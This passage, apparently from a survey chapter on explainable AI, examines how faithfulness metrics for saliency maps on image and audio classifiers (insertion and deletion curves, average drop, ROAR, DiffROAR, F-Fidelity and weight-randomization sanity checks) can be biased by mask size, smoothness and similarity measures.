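A high insertion score shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the class under the chosen fill. It doesn't show that the network used those pixels in the same way in the original image. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the difference by optimising maps for insertion alone, separately for each image. They then checked whether the resulting scores depended on the same internal features as the original prediction. In one of the last layers, they switched off channels one by one, always choosing the channel whose loss hurt the original prediction most, until the class probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion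 test with those channels still off. The results for VGG16 on ImageNet were:

| Map | Insertion area | Deletion area | Share of insertion area left with channels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 39% |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 36% |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 79% |
| Optimised, with a constraint on internal activations | 0.512 | 0.117 | 36% |

The optimised maps had by far the best insertion area, but they kept most of it after the channels behind the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method, so less damage to the network doesn't by itself explain the difference. The optimised maps also had a worse deletion area than Grad-CAM, so optimising for one test didn't produce a ranking that did well on the other.

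The same optimisation could also make networks predict a requested class from an entirely black picture. It succeeded for 93 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the network. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the optimisation must have created the pattern that produced the prediction. Zhang and McMillan's constraint blocks changes that would push internal activations further from their values on the original image. It reduced the success rate on black pictures to 0.1 percent, but also removed much of the gain in insertion.

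Switching off channels can also create off-distribution inputs to later layers, putting the network into internal states that no real image would cause. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge this and use the measure to compare methods, without setting a threshold for faithfulness. The black-picture test doesn't require switching off channels.

Ra-NEM is less able to exploit a particular image, because a single network must produce the maps for all images and work with three fills. But its training rewards only the effect of keeping the top-ranked pixels. Møller and colleagues derive the deletion area from the insertion area using an identity that holds if deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, whereas the usual test removes the highest-ranked first. Their experiments also do not check whether the classifier reaches its answer through the same internal features as before. To address the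 risk of such shortcuts, Schinagl and colleagues removed whole regions instead of single pixels during training and varied the grid size.

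## How a mask's size changes its faithfulness score

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of a map's scores. Tests that need less computation use the scores themselves. They scale the map to a soft mask, multiply the input by it once, and measure how the class probability changes. The result then also depends on how much of the input the mask keeps, so two maps with the same ranking can get opposite results.

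### Scores from a single multiplication

Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability of the class $c$ that the model predicts for the whole input $x$. Five scores are common, each averaged over a dataset:

| Score | Value for one input | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | $\max(0,\ f_c(x) - f_c(M \odot x))\,/\,f_c(x)$ | lower |
| Average increase | 1 if $f_c(M \odot x) > f_c(x)$, otherwise 0 | higher |
| Average gain | $\max(0,\ f_c(M \odot x) - f_c(x))\,/\,(1 - f_c(x))$ | higher |
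| Input fidelity | 1 if the model predicts the same class for $M \odot x$, otherwise 0 | higher |
| FF (faithfulness on spectra) | $f_c(x) - f_c((1 - M) \odot x)$ | higher |

If the original probability is 0.6 and the masked input gets 0.45, the drop is 25 percent. If the masked input gets 0.7, the drop is 0, the input counts as an increase, and the gain is 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, or 25 percent. Four of the five metrics keep what the map highlights, and FF removes it. Papers don't use the metrics' names consistently. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) uses "average drop" to mean the fall after darkening the highlighted parts, so higher is better.

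In the earlier example, the image's regions A, B and C add 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the class score. We assume that dimming a region reduces its contribution proportionally.

| Mask over (A, B, C) | Mask mean | Average drop | FF |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.17), proportional to the contributions | 0.56 | 23% | 0.77 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0.003), the same mask divided by 50 | 0.01 | 98% | 0.02 |
| (0.8, 0.9, 1), the wrong order | 0.90 | 15% | 0.85 |
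| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The faint mask in the second row fails both tests. Keeping what it highlights leaves an almost black picture, and removing it dims region A by only 2 percent. But the mask ranks the regions correctly, and its deletion and insertion areas are the same as those of the first mask. A single extreme gradient can make a mask this faint. The mask with the wrong order scores better on both tests than the correctly ordered one because it is larger.

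A larger mask keeps more evidence when the classifier sees only the part of the input the mask selects, and removes more when that part is deleted. Using both tests therefore doesn't penalize a mask for being too large.

### Masks that let nearly everything through

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploited the effect of mask size with Fake-CAM, a mask that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left pixel. On VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 percent and an average increase of 45.5 percent, compared with 66.4 and 5.9 percent for Grad-CAM. The best real method, Score-CAM, had 26.1 and 24.8 percent. It weights each channel by how much of the class score remains when that channel masks the image.

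A mask of all ones scores 0 on average increase, because it leaves the probability unchanged. Blacking out one corner pixel raises the probability by a tiny amount nearly half the time, and average increase counts any rise, however small. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) introduced average gain in *Opti-CAM* to measure the size of the rise as well. The table shows their percentages for ResNet50, including those for their own method, Opti-CAM. It adjusts the weights of a Grad-CAM-like map separately for each image to maximise the class logit of the masked image.

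| Mask | Average drop | Average increase | Average gain | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Average gain exposes Fake-CAM, but it also scores Opti-CAM far above Grad-CAM, while both curves rank Grad-CAM higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a bias in the curves towards small, compact maps. It could equally come from Opti-CAM's training, which optimises almost exactly what the first three columns measure.

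Poppi and colleagues proposed a different repair called ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities: 1 minus the average drop, 1 minus the mask mean, and the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image. Fake-CAM scores almost zero because its mask mean is almost 1. However, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found that a mask of 0.5 nearly everywhere does about as well as real maps on both average drop and ADCC. If a network still recognises the picture at half brightness, the three quantities for such a mask are about 1, 0.5 and 1, which gives an ADCC of 0.75. Grad-CAM had the same ADCC on ResNet-50 in the tests by Poppi and colleagues.

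In Domeniconi and colleagues' comparisons with planted ground truth, average drop also had the weakest correlation with the correct answer of any measure. Some researchers have stopped using it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) leaves out average drop and average increase because of Zhang and colleagues' critique, and reports deletion and insertion instead.

### Faint masks on audio

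The image critiques concern masks that are too large, but on audio, gradient maps produce masks that are too small. Paissan and colleagues trained CNN14, a 12-layer convolutional network, on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds in 50 classes. In one test, they added white noise 3 decibels quieter than the recordings, which left the classifier with 38.6 percent accuracy. They applied each mask to the linear spectrogram.

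| Mask | Mask mean | Input fidelity | FF | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| L-MAC | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| All ones | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | – |

L-MAC, the paper's own method, trains a network to produce masks. Average drop ranks the five methods in nearly the same order, and the all-ones mask has a perfect average drop of 0. That mask's FF of 0.34 is the difference between the class scores for the full recording and for silence, so it is a practical ceiling for the other masks.

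A mask with an average value of 0.01 could pass 1 percent of the cells at full amplitude or all of them at 1 percent. The Gini index allows a rough guess at which is closer, though this is an inference that Paissan and colleagues don't report. SmoothGrad's index of 0.84 matches a mask with equal values on 16 percent of the cells and zeros elsewhere, which would pass those cells at about 6 percent of their amplitude to average 0.01. L-MAC's numbers match a mask that covers 8 percent of the cells at about 75 percent. Real masks aren't this uniform, but the difference is large enough to suggest that SmoothGrad's mask is faint rather than narrow. Using it to keep the highlighted cells would make them about 24 decibels quieter, and using it to remove them would make them only about half a decibel quieter.

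If so, its low scores say little about whether SmoothGrad ranked the right cells first. They partly reflect how the software scaled the gradients.

Two other results show the effect of size more directly. Listen-to-Interpret, from Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, splits a recording into recurring sound patterns and keeps those whose relevance exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps fewer patterns without changing their order. As Paissan and colleagues raised it, FF and input fidelity fell at every step. (Average drop improved at the same time, which is odd when less sound remains. Empty masks may again be the reason.)

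In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) first trained a classifier to detect a short burst of noise in speech, so they knew what the saliency map should mark. The map clearly marked the burst, yet FF was typically poor because subtracting a soft mask left enough of the noise for the classifier to detect. To address this problem in classifiers that distinguish real from synthetic speech, they added up or averaged the map's scores within each phoneme, the basic unit of speech sound, and removed the highest-scoring phonemes completely.

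| FF for synthetic speech from | Integrated Gradients, raw mask | Integrated Gradients, whole phonemes | Random phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron2 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| FastSpeech2 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For FastSpeech2, removing random phonemes scored 270 times as high as the raw map, so most of the improvement came from removing whole stretches of sound. The map itself added 0.08, which may be an overestimate because Gupta and colleagues chose the preprocessing that gave the most faithful maps for each speech synthesizer, and the random selection had no such advantage. For Tacotron2, the plain gradient with whole phonemes scored 0.015, worse than random selection.

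Mask size doesn't fully explain the scores. Integrated Gradients scores more than twice as high as SmoothGrad on both tests, although their mask means are the same to two decimals (rounding could hide a considerable difference in size). SHAP, with a mask mean of 0.004, kept the predicted class in 12 percent of recordings, while the plain gradient, with a mask four times as large, kept it in 6 percent.

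### L-MAC's small mask

L-MAC has a smaller mask than Grad-CAM and higher scores, so its advantage can't come from letting more sound through. It works like this:

1. The classifier, with its weights fixed, processes a recording and passes the activations of its four deepest blocks to a second network, the decoder.
2. The decoder enlarges them into a mask for the linear spectrogram $X$.
3. The classifier processes the masked-in and masked-out parts separately.
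4. Training adjusts the decoder, but not the classifier, to minimise a loss.

With $c$ as the class that the classifier originally predicted, the loss is

$$-\lambda_{\text{in}} \log f_c(M \odot X) + \lambda_{\text{out}} \log f_c\big((1-M) \odot X\big) + \lambda_s \sum_{i} M_i.$$

The first term rewards masks that keep the class probability high, the second rewards masks whose removal makes it low, and the third penalises large masks. Paissan and colleagues describe the second term as encouraging smaller masks. That seems backwards, because a larger mask removes more of the evidence, and their all-ones mask has the highest FF in the table above. The penalty in the third term keeps the masks small.

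The test scores measure nearly the same things as L-MAC's training loss. A low first term means a low average drop and high input fidelity, and a low second term means a high FF. Comparing L-MAC with gradient maps on these scores therefore somewhat favours L-MAC, since gradient maps aren't trained on this loss. L-MAC still had to generalise, because the test recordings were new and training had used everyday background noise rather than white noise. Its masks also change when random numbers replace the classifier's weights, so they depend on the classifier.

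White noise has energy in every cell of the spectrogram, so a mask could in principle produce the shape of a dog's bark from noise alone. L-MAC's masks raised the probability of the predicted class in 84 percent of the recordings, although most of those predictions were wrong. The simplest explanation is that the masks removed noise that had made the classifier less certain. But the scores don't show whether the masks uncovered evidence or created it, and Zhang and McMillan found that optimised masks can create it in images. Running L-MAC on recordings of pure noise would be a useful check.

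The results with speech in the background, which fills the spectrogram less evenly, make carving a less likely explanation. With speech, L-MAC's input fidelity was 0.83 and its mask mean was 0.05, compared with 0.73 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM. L-MAC also did well on UrbanSound8k, a dataset of city sounds, with a second sound mixed into each recording. Grad-CAM and L-MAC kept the prediction about equally often (0.86 and 0.85), but Grad-CAM's mask mean was 0.60 and L-MAC's was 0.24. L-MAC also had the higher FF (0.77 compared with 0.61), despite removing much less.

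So L-MAC finds small parts of a recording that are enough to produce the classifier's answer, and removing them largely destroys that answer. But the comparison doesn't show that gradient maps highlight the wrong parts.

Average increase and average gain are also biased in favour of L-MAC, because a mask scores higher on them when it leaves out the parts of the input that lowered the class score. Someone who wants to know why a classifier was only 35 percent sure of its answer needs to see those parts too.

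### Comparing masks of the same size

Dividing a faithfulness score by the mask's size overcorrects for size. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) uses this correction in "positive map density", which divides the class probability for the masked-in image by the mask mean. Applying the same division to input fidelity in the white-noise test gives about 14 for L-MAC and 30 for SHAP, even though SHAP's masks changed the predicted class in 88 percent of recordings.

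A better approach is to turn every map into a binary mask of the same area. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) keeps the top 15 percent of pixels from each map before computing the drop and increase, and *Shap-CAM* (2022) also limits the number of positive pixels. In the white-noise test, one could keep the top 6 percent of cells from every method's map, to match the mean of L-MAC's mask. This would rule out the faintness of SmoothGrad's mask as an explanation for its low score. Masks of equal area can still cover different amounts of sound energy, because one map may select loud cells and another nearly silent ones, so it would help to report the energy removed as well.

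Any single area for the mask is an arbitrary choice. If the classifier needs 3 percent of the cells, a 15 percent mask includes many it doesn't need, and if it needs 30 percent, a 15 percent mask fails even if the map is perfect. Deletion and insertion curves and ROAD test many areas, but they ignore the mask's scale. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a map to the power of one eighth, which makes a mask much larger without changing the order of the cells, and the map's ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They consider this a weakness because such a test can't distinguish a focused map from a broad one with the same order, but it is an advantage when comparing methods whose masks differ eighteenfold in size. A curve can also help find the right size. *F-Fidelity* (2024) recovered the known size of an explanation from the point where its fidelity curve changed direction.

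If the values matter, one can compare each mask with shuffled copies of itself. Shuffling moves the values to random cells but preserves the mean, the Gini index and every other property that doesn't depend on position, so any difference in score comes from location. In the three-region example, the correct mask has a kept score of 0.77 and its shuffled copies average 0.56, a ratio of 1.38. The faint mask has exactly the same ratio. The large mask with the wrong order scores 0.85, but its shuffled copies average 0.90, so the error shows up as a ratio below 1. The ratios would be less tidy for real networks, which aren't additive. The comparison needs only a few more runs of the classifier per input.

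Random shuffling breaks a solid mask into scattered cells, which may affect a network differently from a block of the same size. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem because their random comparison also removes whole phonemes. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, use another method that would also work here. They test whether several models that detect disease in poultry recordings highlight the same cells more often than chance. They keep each map's highest-scoring cells and shift the resulting mask in time by a random amount, moving whatever runs off the end back to the start, so that the mask's timing changes but its shape doesn't.

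A time shift would fail as a control for faithfulness when the sound is steady. A mask over the constant hum of a fan looks the same after any time shift, so it could never score higher than its control, even if the classifier relied entirely on the hum. Shifting the mask in frequency would move it off the hum, but perhaps into a band with so little energy that almost any mask would look more faithful than the control.

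## Tests that retrain the model or randomize its weights

The main problem with deletion tests is that the classifier never trained on images with holes, and filling the holes with more natural content can only partly solve this. Retraining tests address the problem by training a new classifier on images with the same holes. Weight-randomization tests leave the images intact and replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers to check whether the saliency map changes. In early results from both kinds of test, some popular maps did no better than procedures that ignore the model.

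### ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed the best-known retraining test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain):

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed fraction of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average value of each colour channel.
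3. Train a new classifier of the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

The researchers removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. As controls that don't depend on the model, they also removed pixels in random order and in the order given by a Sobel filter, a classical edge detector.

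A ResNet-50 classified intact ImageNet photographs with 76.7 percent accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information.

The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet.

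| Ranking used for removal | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel edge filter | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Integrated Gradients | 58.3 | 29.4 |
| VarGrad, Integrated Gradients | 57.5 | 25.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, plain gradient | 41.6 | 11.1 |
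| VarGrad, plain gradient | 39.2 | 10.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal, and ordinary SmoothGrad didn't improve them. On Food-101, a dataset of dishes, removing the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 83.1 percent, close to the 84.5 percent on intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random removal.

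Suppose one pixel's derivative is 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four noisy copies of an image, and another pixel's is 1 on all four. SmoothGrad gives the two pixels scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0. The two variants therefore give high scores to pixels whose derivatives are large but keep changing sign, whereas SmoothGrad's averaging cancels those derivatives out. Hooker and colleagues observed that the average gradient is often close to zero, in which case the two variants give nearly the same scores.

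The signs of the scores also explain part of the basic methods' poor results. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so removing the top 90 percent left the pixels with the most negative scores, which can also matter. On Food-101, networks trained on only the 10 percent of pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores reached 82.4 percent accuracy, and networks trained on only the lowest 10 percent reached 80.9 percent, compared with about 68 percent for a random 10 percent. Both ends of the ranking were more informative than average, although the positions of the pixels may also have revealed information. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic methods' scores before ranking, which removes the sign, the methods did slightly better than random. The evidence shows that the basic maps were a weak guide to which pixels were informative,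 but not that they were worse than chance.

ROAR also works on sound. Paissan and colleagues removed cells from spectrograms of environmental sounds and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell faster when they removed cells in the order given by L-MAC, their trained mask generator, than when they removed cells at random.

### What a low ROAR score can hide

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. A toy example that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining also illustrates this problem. Four of its 16 features contain a weak signal about the label, and all 16 contain varying amounts of the same strong noise. The ranking they tested puts the 12 features without signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which makes the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until removal reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues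 conclude that retraining exposed a completely incorrect ranking.

But the original model, a linear one fitted by least squares, does use those 12 features. It estimates the shared noise from them and subtracts it from the other four. Removing them breaks this model, while a new model can learn to cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. A saliency map is supposed to show what the original model depended on, and the ranking is correct that it depended on the 12 features. The ranking is wrong about where the information is, which is what ROAR tests.

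Redundant features can make a correct map score poorly for the same reason. If two features are identical and the model uses only the first, a faithful map ranks the first one highest. When that feature is removed, the retrained model uses the second instead, so accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some features, such as those with L1 regularization, unless the ignored features are removed first. They consider it valid for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute. They also vary the fraction of features removed, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of a redundant feature is gone.

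Photographs are so redundant that a network retrained with a random tenth of the pixels still reached 63.5 percent accuracy. A retrained network can work out an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing object. ROAR therefore favours smooth maps over grainy ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

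Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods on ROAR and Integrated Gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy didn't fall for Integrated Gradients until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM again did well, slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps made them do about as well as Grad-CAM's, even though smoothing a finished map adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, which fills gaps by interpolation.

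Removing single pixels at random is therefore a poor control for smooth maps. Fairer controls would be removing randomly placed blobs of the same size, or removing a disc in the centre of the picture, since photographers tend to put the object there.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, and Rong and colleagues later measured this leak. The leak raises the accuracy of retrained networks, so it makes good maps look bad. It can't explain VarGrad's accuracy of 10 percent, because a leak would have made that figure higher. A large fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels contained information about the class that the rest of the image didn't duplicate, but not that the original classifier used that information. If accuracy doesn't fall, the map may be wrong, but redundancy or a leak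 could also be the cause.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of the ranking. Their test, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the top fraction $k$ of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom fraction $k$, with all other pixels set to zero. The score is the difference in accuracy:

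$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept}).$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the pixels ranked lowest were more useful for classification than those ranked highest. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, which avoids the problem with signs.

They tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on four image datasets. The gradients of ordinary networks gave mixed results:

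- For a small fully connected network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the score was positive at every fraction below 100 percent.
- For the same type of network on Fashion-MNIST, the gradient did no better than a random ranking at most fractions.
- For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever the images kept less than 40 percent of the pixels.

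Adversarially trained networks had positive DiffROAR scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised the scores further. On SVHN with 10 percent of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the ordinary network. We saw earlier that adversarial training makes Integrated Gradients maps sparser. The DiffROAR results provide some evidence that it also makes maps more faithful, at least for the plain gradient.

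This evidence has the same weaknesses as ROAR. If adversarial training makes gradient maps smoother, the test's bias towards smooth maps would raise their scores, and the positions of the kept pixels can reveal the class. Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison without retraining and got qualitatively similar results, though these varied more between architectures. The difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks therefore doesn't depend entirely on retraining.

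Shah and colleagues also have an explanation that doesn't rely on retraining. In many datasets, the object's position varies between images. They suspect that the gradient of an ordinary network highlights places where useful evidence appears in *other* images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they built images with a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other. When the digit could be in either half, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, even though blanking the pattern almost never changed the prediction. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit even when its position varied. Shah and colleagues don't know why adversarial training prevents the leakage.

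### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* fine-tunes an existing network once instead of retraining new ones. During fine-tuning, it removes random parts of each input, up to a fraction $\beta$. The network gets used to missing parts, but it can't learn to associate the shape of a gap with a class, since the gaps don't depend on any saliency map. The same fine-tuned network can also be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

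The test itself also limits how much it removes:

1. Use the saliency map to mark the $s$ highest-ranked elements.
2. Remove a random selection of the marked elements, never more than the fraction $\beta$ of the whole input.
3. Repeat with random selections of unmarked elements.
4. For each case, record how far accuracy falls. For a good map, it should fall a lot in step 2 and little in step 3.

Suppose an image has 50,176 pixels, the map marks 20,000 of them and $\beta$ is 0.1. Half the marked pixels is 10,000, but the cap limits removal to 5,017. The altered image then has no more missing pixels than the images used in fine-tuning. However, its missing pixels are all inside the marked region, while in fine-tuning they could be anywhere, so the inputs are closer to the training distribution but don't match it exactly.

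Tests of faithfulness are hard to check because nobody knows which map of a real network is the most faithful. *F-Fidelity* avoids this problem by making copies of one explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise. The least noisy copy should rank first and the noisiest last, so the correct order is known. A test is judged by how closely its ranking matches this order, measured by rank correlation. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered the order better than earlier tests. The simple test, which removes all marked elements from inputs to the original network, sometimes gave completely random explanations better scores than explanations that matched the ground truth.

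This is a useful minimum requirement, but it is easier than comparing real methods. Because all the copies come from one method and differ only in noise, a test could rank them perfectly and still be biased toward smooth maps over grainy ones, or small masks over large ones. The order is also correct only if the original method was reasonably faithful, because adding noise to a bad map need not make it worse. Fine-tuning changes the network too. The fine-tuned network starts from the original weights, so it is probably closer to the original network than one trained from scratch, but it could still have learned to rely on other parts of the input.

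### The cascading randomization test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked the more basic question of whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Their main test randomizes the learned weights layer by layer.

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
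3. Also randomize the next layer down, compute the map again, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A method passes if the maps change a lot. If they stay the same, they can't help anyone find faults in the model, since a network that has learned nothing would produce the same maps.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps in four ways. They computed the rank correlation of the pixel scores, once with their signs and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and the correlation between the maps' edge directions.

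"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The two guided maps hardly changed whichever layers were randomized, both on the image network Inception v3 and on smaller networks. This is expected from the proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input in a random network. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map neatly outlined the bones, but so did the map from the same architecture with entirely random weights, and the two were practically indistinguishable.

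Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a less clear result. A bird remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was randomized.

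Multiplication by the input explains the difference. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 5, 10), the learned gradient is (1, −2, 2, −1) and a random gradient is (−1, 1, −1, 1.5). The products are (0, 0, 10, −10) and (0, 0, −5, 15). In absolute value, both maps are dark in the first two places and bright in the last two, but their nonzero values have opposite signs. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the test takes absolute values, which is a choice about how to display the map.

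In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. The network could not have learned from these labels what a 0 or a 7 looks like. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A map that passes would pass equally well if we reversed the sign of every score, even though its ranking would then be backwards.

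### Why a faithful map might fail

A map can also stay the same for legitimate reasons. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorted the 2018 results. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so trained and random networks both respond to it, and their maps look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs, which mostly have one object in the centre, may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

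Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, a digit appeared with a rectangle or a circle. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit when the network was trained to name the digit, and the shape when it was trained to name the shape.

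Guided Backpropagation passes the test on these tasks, so it isn't completely independent of the weights. The evidence is example pictures rather than measured similarities, and it doesn't show that the method can separate two classes within one network, which is where its theory is weakest. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that both methods pass once the task is suitable, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

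In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined why two tests rank saliency methods differently. When a model's weights are randomized, maps from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP change less than those from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the class score fell faster for Guided Backpropagation and LRP than for the other two methods. They looked for the cause of the disagreement in the randomization test, though they acknowledge that removal tests such as blurring are also imperfect.

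One cause is the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with average values $a$ and $b$, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the averages, and the second compares the patterns through their variances and covariance:

$$\frac{k + 2ab}{k + a^2 + b^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{q + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the second factor is close to 0. A "method" that draws new random numbers for every map would therefore pass the test almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for squared error. The plain gradient of a deep network resembles noise, so it gets a good score partly for being noisy. The more noise a map contains, the less its score reveals about the effect of the weights.

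The other cause is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. Binder and colleagues describe three ways in which this can preserve a faithful map:

- If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, such as one in a smooth patch of lake, no change to the upper layers can make it matter. A faithful map must give it a score of zero before and after.
- In ResNets, shortcut connections carry activations past the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, and rightly so, because the model had barely changed.
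- Strong activations usually still dominate when random weights multiply them. Suppose that one group of activations makes a positive total contribution to a unit. The probability that equally many activations, each at most a tenth as large, contribute more is at most about 3 percent.

Binder and colleagues still agree that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend randomization only as a yes-or-no test and reject ranking a method higher because its maps change more. They also suggest leaving out pixels that the lower layers ignore and the part of the map that passes through shortcuts, but this would require a different test for each architecture.

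### Grad-CAM on images and on audio

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM was sensitive to the weights of Inception v3. In 2024, Paissan and colleagues applied the cascading test to CNN14, their classifier of environmental sounds, and measured similarity with SSIM. Grad-CAM failed this test because its maps remained practically unchanged, whereas L-MAC's masks changed quickly once the randomization reached the deeper convolutional blocks.

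The two results conflict less than the verdicts do, and the verdicts most likely differ because of the choice of similarity measure. In the 2018 measurements, Grad-CAM also scored near the top of the SSIM scale, in the same cluster as Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. If Adebayo and colleagues had used only SSIM, as Paissan and colleagues did for their measurements, Grad-CAM might have failed in 2018 too.

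SSIM also favors Grad-CAM's smooth maps. Where two maps are both zero, their means, variances and covariance are all 0, so each factor in the SSIM formula is 1 and the similarity is perfect. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and enlarges a small grid of cells to cover the whole image, which can create large flat areas. These areas would raise its SSIM even if the highlights changed.

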